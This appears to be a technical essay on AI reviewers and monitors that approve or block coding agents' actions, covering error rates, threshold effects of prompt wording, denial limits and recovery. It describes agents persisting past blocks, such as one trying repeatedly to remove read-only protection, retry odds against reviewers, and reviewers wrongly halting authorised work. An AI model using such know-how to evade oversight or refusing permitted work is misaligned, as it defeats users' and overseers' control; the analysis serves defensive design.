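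The case for failing open is that most actions are safe and a temporary fault should not stop a long task. Goose's reviewer also uses the same model and provider as the agent, so a complete outage would stop the agent anyway. If failures are rare and random, failing open adds few missed unsafe actions. Suppose the reviewer from the first example, which missed 20% of unsafe actions and blocked 5% of safe ones, fails on 1% of reviews. Failing open would raise its miss rate to 20.8%, while failing closed would raise its false-positive rate to about 6%, blocking nine or ten more of the 980 safe actions.

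Under the adversarial assumption, the reviewer's failures may not be random. If an agent or an attacker could cause the reviewer to fail, a reviewer that fails open would approve whatever they wanted, and its miss rate for those actions would be 100%. If it failed closed, they could only cause a delay. This is a strong reason to fail closed for any action that could do serious harm, and to let harmless actions such as reading files skip review so that the agent can keep working when the reviewer fails.

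Failing closed can also make a broken reviewer look very safe. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked a small model for a detailed, structured review of each operation. None of the 80 forbidden operations ran, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because its answers were unusable, and only 10 of the 80 permitted operations ran. When the researchers forced the answers into a fixed format, 71 permitted operations ran and still no forbidden ones did.

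Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they gave Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. A developer whose reviewer fails closed therefore has to count blocks caused by a missing verdict separately from real denials.

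## How suspicious instructions change the false-positive rate

In the first invented example, the suspicious instruction was assumed to lower the reviewer's threshold, c, and leave its discrimination, d′, unchanged. A warning could raise d′ in a real model by making the model read a script more closely and notice a deletion it would otherwise have overlooked.

A direct test would show one reviewer the same safe and unsafe agent actions twice, once with neutral instructions and once with suspicious ones. Searches up to December 2026 found no published experiment that did this. Anthropic came close when it reworded auto mode's instructions on consent, but the rewording was unsuccessful and the company published no figures. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related tasks, in which models look for flaws in code, other models' answers or solutions to math problems.

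### What a warning should do in theory

Suppose a miss does harm M and a false positive does harm F. An ideal reviewer blocks an action when the expected harm of allowing it exceeds the expected harm of blocking it. By Bayes' rule, that means blocking when

(probability of the evidence if unsafe ÷ probability if safe) > (safe actions ÷ unsafe actions) × (F ÷ M)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence about this particular action points to danger. The right side depends only on how common unsafe actions are and how much each error costs. With two bell curves of equal width, the left side equals e^(d′ × c) at the threshold, so the best threshold is

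c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(safe ÷ unsafe) × (F ÷ M)]

A warning that unsafe actions are common, or that a miss would be disastrous, changes only the right side. It contains no information about the action under review, so an ideal reviewer lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged. In the invented example, the original threshold of 0.40 is best if a miss does about 18 times as much harm as a false positive. The suspicious reviewer's threshold of −0.40 is best if a miss does about 133 times as much.

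Lowering the threshold for flagging is a sensible response to an accurate warning. It causes problems when the warning exaggerates the danger, or when the developer mistakes the higher recall for better judgement. Language models are also not ideal reviewers. In experiments, some warnings barely affect them, while other sentences affect them a great deal.

### The same code with different warnings

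In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a verdict on each of 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 safe counterparts. They changed only the text around the code. One version included a reassurance that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms, and another included an alarming warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a damaging security breach.

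The alarming sentence raised GPT 5.2's recall by 21.5 percentage points and its false-positive rate by 21.7 points, compared with the reassuring sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall rose by 13.6 points and its false-positive rate by 18.7. All eight models caught more vulnerabilities with the alarming sentence.

Other cues had much the same effect. Shahriar and colleagues varied who had supposedly written the code, such as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, and what an earlier automated check had supposedly found. Across 48 combinations of model, cue and phrasing, a one-point rise in recall came with a rise of about 0.99 points in the false-positive rate. They compare the cues to a volume knob that turns up or down how readily a model calls code vulnerable.

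Nearly all of the gap in recall between the two versions came from the reassuring sentence about false alarms. Compared with neutral instructions, that sentence lowered average recall by 25.4 points, while the warning about missed vulnerabilities lowered it by 0.2 points.

The warning did not consistently raise recall, even in models with room to improve. GPT 5.2 already caught 90% of the vulnerable functions under neutral instructions, but three of the other models caught only 33% to 52%, and the warning changed their recall by between −7 and +8 points. The researchers suggest that models already associate looking for vulnerabilities with preventing breaches, so the warning adds little. Keeping the development pipeline moving is a less common consideration in a security review, so mentioning it gives the model a new reason to call code safe.

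If reviewers of agent actions respond similarly, telling them not to interrupt the user could do more harm than a warning about attackers could undo. The sample rules in goose include a similar instruction to err towards allowing.

Rewording the task itself had the opposite pattern, with the suspicious version changing recall more. Compared with neutral wording, asking models to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines lowered recall by an average of 3.5 points, while asking them to identify violations raised it by 16.1. The second wording raised the false-positive rate by about 20 points, so it too increased false positives more than recall. LLaMA 3.3 was the only one of the eight models whose recall rose more than its false-positive rate.

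The table gives the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Wording | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Stresses the cost of false alarms | 53% | 49% | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Stresses the cost of a missed vulnerability | 67% | 67% | 0.00 | −0.44 |
| Verify that the code follows the guidelines | 76% | 68% | 0.21 | −0.58 |
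| Identify violations of the guidelines | 92% | 92% | 0.05 | −1.41 |

The threshold ranges from about zero to −1.41, while d′ never exceeds 0.3. Some of the variation in d′ is probably chance, since the margin of error is almost ±0.2 with 435 functions of each kind.

These low values of d′ are also the study's main weakness as evidence about reviewers. Under neutral instructions, the eight models flagged between 28% and 91% of the safe functions, and none was much better than guessing at telling them from the vulnerable ones. A warning can't reduce discrimination much when it is already close to chance, so the results don't show how a warning affects a reviewer with a d′ of 2 or 3. The models also had to judge isolated functions and explain themselves in ten words or fewer, which may have kept them from examining the code more closely in response to a warning.

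The cues had the opposite of the expected effect on some models. Telling GPT 5.2 that an automated analysis had marked the code as vulnerable lowered its recall by 9 points compared with the neutral prompt. Telling it that a principal security engineer had written the code made it slightly stricter, while most of the other models became more lenient. A designer therefore can't be sure that alarming text will make a given reviewer stricter.

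The researchers also read GPT 5.2's explanations for nine vulnerable functions that it had called safe under neutral instructions but flagged when the supposed author was the security engineer. It named the real vulnerability in two cases, was partly right in two and was clearly wrong in five. All nine count toward recall. When a reviewer checks actions, a correct block prevents the harm even if the reason is invented. But an agent that receives the reason, as it does in auto mode, may fix a problem that doesn't exist and propose the dangerous part again.

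### Asking for evidence or showing examples

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a more careful prompt can avoid the trade-off between false alarms and missed misbehaviour. It tested several prompts on monitor models, which had to decide whether another model's response contained misbehaviour. Its 3,010 samples come in pairs, with one harmful and one harmless response to the same kind of task. The misbehaviour includes breaking safety rules or violating permissions, giving in to a misleading hint, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

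Across 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-positive rates (a correlation of −0.54). The correlation is only moderate because the models also differ in ability, and a few did fairly well on both measures. Comparing models also cannot show how rewriting the instructions affects a single model, so the researchers gave four models the same cases with three prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked only for a verdict. In the evidence prompt, they asked the monitor to identify any misbehaviour, quote it exactly and rate its severity. The third prompt was the plain prompt with a few labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses added.

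| Monitor | Prompt | Miss rate | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain | 36% | 32% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| | Evidence | 25% | 50% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| | Examples | 18% | 48% | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Plain | 17% | 41% | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| | Evidence | 13% | 53% | 1.1 | −0.6 |
| | Examples | 22% | 35% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 15% | 36% | 1.4 | −0.3 |
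| | Evidence | 7% | 58% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| | Examples | 11% | 46% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | Plain | 30% | 39% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| | Evidence | 20% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| | Examples | 30% | 29% | 1.1 | 0.0 |

For the first three monitors, the prompts changed discrimination (d′) by less than 0.2 but moved the decision threshold (c) by as much as 0.5. The labelled examples halved GPT-4o-mini's misses but raised its false positives from 32% to 48%. They had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V3, which missed more and raised fewer false positives. Prompts can sometimes improve discrimination, as they did for Qwen3-14B. The evidence prompt reduced both its misses and its false positives, and the labelled examples reduced its false positives without adding misses.

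The evidence prompt raised false positives in three of the four models, even though it tells the monitor to be conservative, not to speculate and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence is insufficient. Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a request for evidence encourages a monitor to over-interpret harmless text. But the prompt also differs from the plain one in several other ways, so the experiment can't identify which sentence caused the increase.

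Training can improve discrimination far more than prompting can, but mainly for the kinds of misbehaviour in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on new insecure code fell from 59% to almost zero, with 3% false positives. The same model missed 86% of code that exploited loopholes, which the training examples did not include. Even after training on all 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of such code, compared with 49% before training.

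After training on insecure code, the larger Qwen3-8B missed 90% of the loophole cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones, so it had almost stopped flagging responses of that kind. Training on answers distorted by misleading hints had the opposite effect on the 4B model, which then missed little in any category but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses. Similarly, a reviewer trained on last year's incidents could do very well on repeats of them but have the wrong threshold for flagging a new kind.

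### Explicit strictness and the effect of earlier reviews

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) measured the effect of instructions that openly ask for strictness or leniency. The models checked step-by-step solutions to math problems for errors. The leniency instruction said that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors, and that reviewers are blamed more for a false alarm than for a missed error. It changed both the share of unsafe cases and the costs in the formula above.

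On solutions that people had verified as correct, this instruction lowered the false-positive rate by 13.9 points for Ministral-3-14B and 4.1 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The rate fell by 1.8 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could be chance. Asking the 35B model for maximum strictness raised its false-positive rate by 12.3 points. It therefore responded more to the request for strictness than to the one for leniency, whereas the models that judged code responded more to reassurance than to the warning about breaches.

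A third instruction, which the researchers call a plain restatement, raised the 35B model's false-positive rate by 6.8 points. That is more than half the effect of the strictness instruction, so some of the strictness effect may come from adding any sentence. Two Gemma models did not respond measurably to any of the three instructions, so the researchers left them out of the main study. For these instructions, the researchers report only false-positive rates, not how many real errors the models found, so we cannot calculate whether the strictness instruction changed d′.

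The main experiment measured both. In one condition, the model checked the solution to a different problem and wrote a correction before it checked the new solution. In the other, the earlier exchange was the same length, but the model only restated a problem. The request to check the new solution had exactly the same wording in each condition.

The earlier check and repair lowered false positives by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. The threshold, c, moved towards accepting solutions in all 15, and the change remained statistically significant in 13 after correcting for the number of tests. No change in discrimination, d′, was significant after that correction, though most of the estimated changes were positive. The experiment was only half as sensitive to a change in d′ as to a change in c, so it could have missed a small improvement in discrimination.

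In this case the more lenient threshold helped. Compared with no earlier exchange, the main wording lowered the three models' false-positive rates by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points, while the share of real errors they found fell by only 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. One of the researchers checked 50 of Ministral's original false positives by hand and judged 41 simply wrong. Most of the others were defensible on a stricter reading of the solution. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, their false-positive rates fell to about 6%, and the earlier exchange no longer improved their overall accuracy, although it still moved the threshold.

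Ministral's false positives fell by a further 5.6 points when the earlier solution had contained a real error, although one might expect finding an error to make a checker more suspicious of the next solution. Mazaheri and Mazaheri could not find a single explanation that fitted all three models. If action reviewers behave similarly, a designer who keeps one conversation open for a series of reviews may shift the threshold without changing the instructions. Anyone who looked only at the blocked actions could easily mistake this shift for progress, because fewer of the blocks would be wrong.

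Instructions can also make discrimination worse. In another part of the study, the prompt included an extra sentence about what would happen after the check, for example that the model would have to correct the solution itself. On the two Qwen models, all 13 statistically significant changes in d′ from these sentences were decreases. The sentences don't sound like warnings, and a developer might well add one just to describe the process.

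These experiments, along with the procedural accounts that made Chen and colleagues' restaurant reviewers stricter, support the view that suspicion mainly moves the threshold. It is less clear how large the effect would be in a current reviewer of agent actions, because most of the models tested are small or have since been replaced. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that cues of sentiment and authority still sway language models released in 2026 when they judge answers, although the order of the answers now hardly matters. Some emotionally reworded prompts changed the verdict of almost every model, while others affected almost none, so a second reviewer given the same wording would often make the same mistake.

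### Instructions that add information

An instruction can improve discrimination if it gives the reviewer information that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues improved discrimination in three products' reviewers by adding statements of permitted scope to users' requests. They also gave nine models, in ten configurations, the same checking procedure. Without the statements, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 25% of authorised ones. With them, both rates were 9%. That raises d′ from about 0.5 to 2.7, a far larger change than any prompt produced in *AutoMonitor-Bench*.

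Stating the permitted scope also made other evidence useful. When the models could see the output of earlier commands but didn't know the scope, they missed 62% of out-of-scope actions, slightly more than without the output. Once they knew the scope, the same output cut misses from 9% to 2%. For example, a list of who owns each job is little help until the reviewer knows whose jobs the agent may cancel. GPT-5.6 Luna was an exception to the general improvement. Without the command outputs, it still blocked 38% of authorised actions after the scope was stated, about as many as before.

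General rules can benefit in the same way as individual requests. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested decision models, which answer fixed questions about an input with probabilities rather than text. The models checked 2,643 artificial tool calls against rules such as a ban on permanent deletion. Each rule was first defined in one sentence, and Beno then added examples of actions it covered and similar actions it did not.

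Recall was higher with the examples than with the short definitions in all 23 models compared, by between 5.5 and 26.1 points, and false positives were lower in 21 of them. For Jev 1.14, recall rose from 89.3% to 98.2% and the false-positive rate fell from 2.5% to 0.8%, which raised d′ from about 3.2 to 4.5. These rates count each rule separately. Users experience a higher error rate, because a wrong match on any one rule can interrupt a harmless action. Jev wrongly matched at least one of 23 rules on 30.6% of harmless actions with the short definitions and on 4.8% with the examples.

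Three strong models did almost as well when Beno wrote the same boundaries as ordinary prose. The strongest models also kept their recall when general descriptions replaced the names of commands and tools in the examples. This suggests they benefited from learning where each rule ended, not just from seeing strings to match. Beno, who works on a commercial product of this kind, used artificial cases with labels that followed the fuller boundaries, so some of the misses under the short definitions may have been reasonable readings of a vague rule. That weakens the comparison as a measure of the models' ability, but the comparison still fairly represents what happens when a developer writes a vague rule.

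In a related experiment on finding errors in text, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) separates the effect of useful information from the effect of adding more text. Without the source that the answers were supposed to follow, a model found 61% of the errors and made 12.4 false positives per error-free answer. With the wrong source, it found 76% but made 20.9 false positives, because it flagged more text and some of the extra flags fell on real errors by chance. With the right source, it found 92% and made 7.5 false positives.

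When a reviewer lacks the facts, its instructions may not be enough, however they are worded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether models could tell when an agent had wrongly reported that a task was complete. Across five models and five kinds of prompt, AUROC on the main set of tasks never exceeded 0.65 (a d′ of about 0.5). For important cases, the study recommends comparing the agent's record directly with the state of the system it worked on.

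An instruction to ignore claims of approval that the user's messages don't confirm is more specific than a general warning. It identifies a kind of evidence that may mislead the reviewer, but adds no facts about the action. If the agent makes false claims of approval and the reviewer follows the instruction, the reviewer should get better at telling acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. The instruction could still make the reviewer stricter in general, which is a reason to test it against a neutrally worded version.

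### A test for new wording

A developer who wants to know whether a suspicious instruction is an improvement has to run it on safe as well as unsafe cases. The safe cases should include actions that look dangerous but that the user clearly requested, since a lower threshold is most likely to block those. A useful comparison has four steps:

1. Run the old and new instructions on the same cases, with the same model and the same evidence.
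2. Run a third version that replaces the suspicious sentence with a neutral one of similar length, to see how much of the change comes from adding any sentence.
3. Repeat the comparison with several phrasings of the instruction. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found more than once that the wording they had chosen in advance gave unrepresentative results.
4. Calculate d′ and c for each version, after setting aside any blocks caused by a missing or unreadable verdict.

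The reviewer's judgement has improved only if d′ rises. If d′ falls, the instruction has made that judgement worse, even if recall went up.

The number of unsafe cases limits how small a change such a test can detect. For a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, 20 unsafe and 980 safe cases give d′ a standard error of about 0.33, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. An apparent rise from 2.49 to 3.29 could easily be due to chance. With 200 unsafe cases, the standard error falls to about 0.12, and a rise of that size would be convincing.

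The formulas also explain why a shift in the threshold is easier to detect than a change in discrimination. If the safe and unsafe cases are separate samples, the standard error of c is half that of d′, because d′ is the difference between two quantities and c is half their sum. A small test may therefore find a clear change in c and no significant change in d′ even when both have changed. To conclude that discrimination stayed the same, a developer needs a narrow range of plausible values for the change in d′.

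A stricter reviewer with the same d′ may still be worth having, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. In the invented example, the suspicious instruction caused 147 extra false positives and prevented three misses, so it is worth adopting only if one miss does more harm than 49 false positives.

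## Keeping false positives few and cheap

The harm a false positive does depends partly on the system around the reviewer. A wrongly blocked command does little harm if the agent finds another way within seconds, but a lot if it halts an overnight job that nobody is watching. A designer can therefore reduce the total harm without improving the reviewer's judgement, by sending it fewer safe actions and making blocks easy to recover from.

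### Reviewing fewer actions

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and 3 interrupted the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted the user. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction in interruptions at roughly 200-fold, and note that the ratios depend on the work and on how users configure the sandbox.

The sandbox also reduces the number of denials. If Auto-review had examined all 10,000 actions and denied the same share, it would have issued about 97 denials instead of 7. The real number would probably have been lower, because actions inside the sandbox tend to be less risky, but each unnecessary review could still block a harmless action.

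OpenAI advises users who see many reviews of mundane actions to adjust the boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. For example, a user can let the agent write to a particular scratch folder, or approve in advance any command that begins with "cargo test", which runs a project's tests. A rule approving every command that begins with "python" would be far too broad. Anthropic says that auto mode suspends such broad rules while it runs and restores them afterwards, but keeps narrow ones such as "npm test".

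Anthropic also combines decisions that would otherwise need separate reviews. A command in Claude Code's sandbox can list the network hosts it needs, and the reviewer judges the command and the hosts together. If the reviewer approves, Claude Code allows connections to those hosts for that command only and checks each connection against the list without another review.

### A quick filter followed by reasoning

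Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", reads the transcript and answers yes or no without reasoning. The action runs if the filter allows it; otherwise the model rereads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. In ordinary use, fewer than one reviewed action in ten needs the slower reasoning, which keeps the cost down.

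The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can lift a block but can't catch an unsafe action that the filter missed. Anthropic therefore tuned the filter to miss as few unsafe actions as possible and accepted its many false positives.

Adding the reasoning stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. By the earlier estimates, d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.07 to 0.85.

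The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the safe actions that the filter had flagged, but only about 11% of the unsafe ones. If Anthropic had kept only the filter and raised its threshold until the false-positive rate fell to 0.4%, the bell-curve model predicts that the filter would have missed about 41% of unsafe actions, compared with 17% for the two stages together.

The evidence that reasoning improved discrimination is thin, because the rise in the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six of the 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic's results on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside give some support. Reasoning raised the miss rate on those attempts from 1.8% to 5.7%. With the same false-positive rates, this implies that d′ rose from about 3.5 to 4.2, a gain similar to the one on the real actions.

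Extra reasoning had a similar effect on OpenAI's code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, tested the reviewer with different limits on computation, using bugs that people had already confirmed. It caught a large share of the serious bugs with little computation, and allowing more mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

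### What the rates mean for 100,000 actions

Suppose auto mode reviews 100,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. The table applies Anthropic's rates to them.

| Reviewer | Unsafe actions caught | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 93 | 7 | 8,490 | 1% |
| Filter and reasoning | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |

Without the reasoning stage, the filter would catch about ten more unsafe actions but block about 8,090 more safe ones, or roughly 780 false blocks for each extra unsafe action caught. Dropping the stage would make sense only if missing one unsafe action did more harm than roughly 780 false blocks.

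Even with reasoning, about five in six blocked actions would be safe. If only 10 of the 100,000 actions were unsafe, precision would drop to 2%. A user who looks through the blocked actions could easily conclude that the reviewer is useless, although it stops 83% of the unsafe actions and allows 99.6% of the safe ones.

Narrow advance approvals improve these numbers. If they exempted half of the safe actions and none of the unsafe ones, false blocks would fall to 200 and precision would rise to 29%, with the same 83 catches. A broad rule that also exempted 10 of the unsafe actions would reduce catches to about 75.

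Small rates also add up over a long session. If an agent submits 200 safe actions and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance of at least one false block. The filter alone would produce 17 false blocks on average.

At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many denials were correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial even if every action were safe.

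### Telling the agent what to do after a denial

If every false positive ended the session, more than half of the 200-action sessions in the example would fail. Both companies instead return the denial to the agent and let it continue. Codex includes the reviewer's reason and tells the agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround or other indirect means. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

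Claude Code gives a similar instruction. In most sessions, the reason it returns is now only the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The agent learns less about how to fix the problem, but it also doesn't receive details that the reviewer may have got wrong.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents, recommends that every refusal name the person, rule or check behind it and state that the action did not run. A bare "denied" makes the agent more likely to retry or look for a way around the refusal. Better wording can discourage this but cannot prevent it.

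An agent may also give up on permitted work if it does not know what it may try next. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on simulated invoices, support tickets and payments. In each case, a request timed out without taking effect, and the agent had to check and resend it. The user had asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment, and with the original wording the models completed only 39 of 576 tasks.

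When the task explained that "exactly one" referred to the final result, not the number of attempts, and listed the recovery steps, the models succeeded 576 times out of 576. In a later test, listing the steps alone was enough for 288 successes out of 288. Retinraj studied timeouts rather than denials, and put the clarification in the task rather than in the error message. But a reviewer's refusal also leaves the agent unsure whether it may try again, and the answer may have to be just as explicit.

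### When the agent cannot recover

OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Anthropic says that a false positive makes the agent retry once, after which it usually finds another path. Neither company gives separate recovery rates for correct and mistaken denials, and two small experiments suggest that these rates could differ greatly.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examined a defence called AttriGuard in tasks that required privileged actions. AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and the agent still completed the authorised task in 12 of those cases. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and in those cases the agent never completed the authorised task.

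*TACT-Bench* (2026) found a similar contrast between guards that check an agent's tool calls. One guard blocked 7.1% of the calls that would have changed something, almost always during attacks. The agent still reached the correct, safe result in 100 of the 109 episodes where this guard blocked a call. Another guard interrupted ten harmless episodes, and all ten failed.

This is probably because a correct denial leaves the right action available, while a mistaken one may remove it. An agent blocked from sending a report to the wrong person can still send it to the right one. If the reviewer blocks the correct recipient, no safer version of the task exists, and an honest agent that obeys the instruction against workarounds has to stop. False positives may do less harm in coding tasks, which often have several acceptable solutions, but these experiments are too small to measure the difference.

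Recovery can be expensive even when it succeeds. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without common corporate restrictions on network access, files and privileges. Ordinary software enforced the restrictions, so the agents saw plain error messages without a reviewer's reasons. The restrictions raised the average cost by about 14% on tasks whose standard solution still worked, and to 2.6 times the original on tasks that needed a different solution.

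The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled its typical cost on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling tools it could not download. On one task it succeeded as often with the restrictions as without them, so a developer who measured only the success rate would have missed the extra cost.

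When no safer route exists, the user has to be able to correct a mistaken block. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes three public incidents in which a coding system blocked actions that people had clearly authorised and left them no way to proceed. In one, Codex's desktop app refused to delete cache folders that the user had checked and approved. Its only explanation was "blocked by policy", and the user could not override the block because the app was set never to ask for approval.

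In another of these cases, a user had agreed to a delegated review, but the approval arrived through another task's output rather than the user's own message, so the system rejected it. An adversarial reviewer should distrust such approval, but the mistake would have done little harm if the system had then asked the user directly. It kept the denial only in memory, so nobody could recover it later.

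### Limiting repeated attempts

Letting an agent continue after a denial also lets it try again. If a reviewer misses a share m of unsafe actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions and the 7% rate Anthropic measured on artificial attacks in August.

| Attempts | 17% miss rate | 7% miss rate |
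|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 10 | 84% | 52% |
| 20 | 98% | 77% |

Without a limit on denials, even a fairly accurate reviewer would eventually approve something unsafe if the agent kept trying. Claude Code's limits are 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, and users cannot change them. Codex ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The 20-denial and 10-denial limits are necessary because an approved action resets the count of consecutive denials.

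These limits can stop an honest agent because false positives cluster. A reviewer that does not recognise a company's server, for example, will keep blocking commands that use it. If false positives were independent, a rate of 0.4% would lead to three safe actions in a row being blocked only about once in 16 million times. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks context about the user's infrastructure. Stopping to ask is useful here too, since the user can supply that context.

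In Claude Code, auto mode resumes when the user approves the action at the prompt. Scripted runs have no user to ask. In March, Anthropic said that Claude Code ended such runs when they reached a limit on denials. According to its current documentation, Claude Code still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working, unless the developer has set up another way to answer permission prompts. A cluster of false positives therefore no longer ends a long job, but an unattended agent can also keep trying after any number of denials. Developers who want to limit those attempts have to add a separate stopping rule.

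According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the best number of denials to allow is an open question, because a low limit ends loops sooner but also cuts off legitimate alternatives.

The table is also based on the unrealistic assumption that attempts are independent. If a reviewer always gave the same answer to the same command, retrying it would never help, and the chance of success would stay at 17%. But an agent that changes its approach after each refusal may improve its chances, because it learns what the reviewer rejects. The true figure could therefore be below or above the one in the table.

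Agents respond differently to being blocked. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* describes one that could not edit several read-only files. The agent tried one way after another to remove the protection and stopped only when the system asked for a password. Another agent in a similar situation checked the file's permissions, changed nothing and told the user about the block. Both agents were blocked by a file setting rather than an AI reviewer, but a limit on repeated denials is meant for agents like the first.

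Agents also often persisted in the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable under the strictest restrictions, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, but the share of runs in which the agent stopped early and failed rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

Runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 denied requests, compared with 1.4 in runs that hit a privilege restriction. Software that retries automatically may have made some of those requests, so the figure does not measure how often a model chose to try again. A limit based on low-level errors could therefore stop many ordinary runs. Counting the reviewer's denials, as Claude Code and Codex do, is a better way to tell whether an agent is trying to get past a boundary.

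### Finding the false alarms worth fixing

A developer who knows which blocks were mistaken can add a trusted server, clarify a rule or exempt a safe command. Finding the mistaken blocks takes work because somebody has to read each case. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how to use a limited amount of this effort.

In a study of 510 alarms from three monitors that judge records of agents' work, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false, depending on the monitor and the test set. This share is one minus precision, so it could be much higher in everyday use, where unsafe actions are much rarer.

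The monitor gave false and genuine alarms similar danger scores, so no cutoff separated them. Instead of sorting the alarms by score, Yan and colleagues trained a model to put the likely false ones first, using 40 runs known to be safe and a larger set of unlabeled alarms.

The difficulty is that the monitor had accepted all 40 of the safe examples, while the false alarms are safe runs that it rejected. A model trained simply to separate the two groups would learn to repeat the monitor's mistakes. The method deals with this in three steps:

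1. It adjusts the safe examples to resemble runs near the monitor's alarm boundary, and reduces the training pressure to treat plausible false alarms as unsafe.
2. It trains several ranking models and teaches a final model the order on which they tend to agree.
3. It refines that order by comparing the alarms with the safe examples and with one another.

The table shows how many of the 239 false alarms a person would find by reading the top of each list. The random-order column gives the expected number, and the new method's results are averages over three training runs.

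| Alarms read | Random order | Monitor's own score | Separate judge model | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (5%) | 13 | 12 | 18 | 23 |
| 52 (10%) | 24 | 24 | 28 | 37 |
| 104 (20%) | 49 | 50 | 50 | 65 |

Ranking the alarms by the monitor's own score was no better than ordering them at random. Asking a small language model to judge each case again helped at the top of the list, but the advantage had almost disappeared a fifth of the way down. The new method also did better on a larger set of 4,054 alarms, where it found 94 false alarms in the top 5% of its list, compared with 66 for the strongest earlier method.

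A developer should not use such a ranking to dismiss alarms automatically. About four of the 27 alarms at the top of the list were genuine, as were about 39 of the top 104. Yan and colleagues leave every alarm in force and use the ranking only to decide what people read first. Their method also examines records of whole runs, so it suits a periodic audit of a reviewer's denials better than a decision that an agent is waiting for.

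### Why a code reviewer can favour precision

OpenAI made a different trade-off for its code reviewer, accepting somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue in their article on code review that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, and that a tool nobody uses protects nothing. They want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

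Here P is the probability that the comment is correct, S is the harm it prevents if so, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the additional cost of a false alarm, including lost trust. Solving for P gives the confidence the reviewer needs before it comments:

P > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If missing a bug would waste an hour, the reviewer should comment when it is more than 21% sure the bug is real. If missing it would waste only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. A correct comment about a typo in somebody's private notebook may not be worth making, because checking the comment could take longer than the typo would waste.

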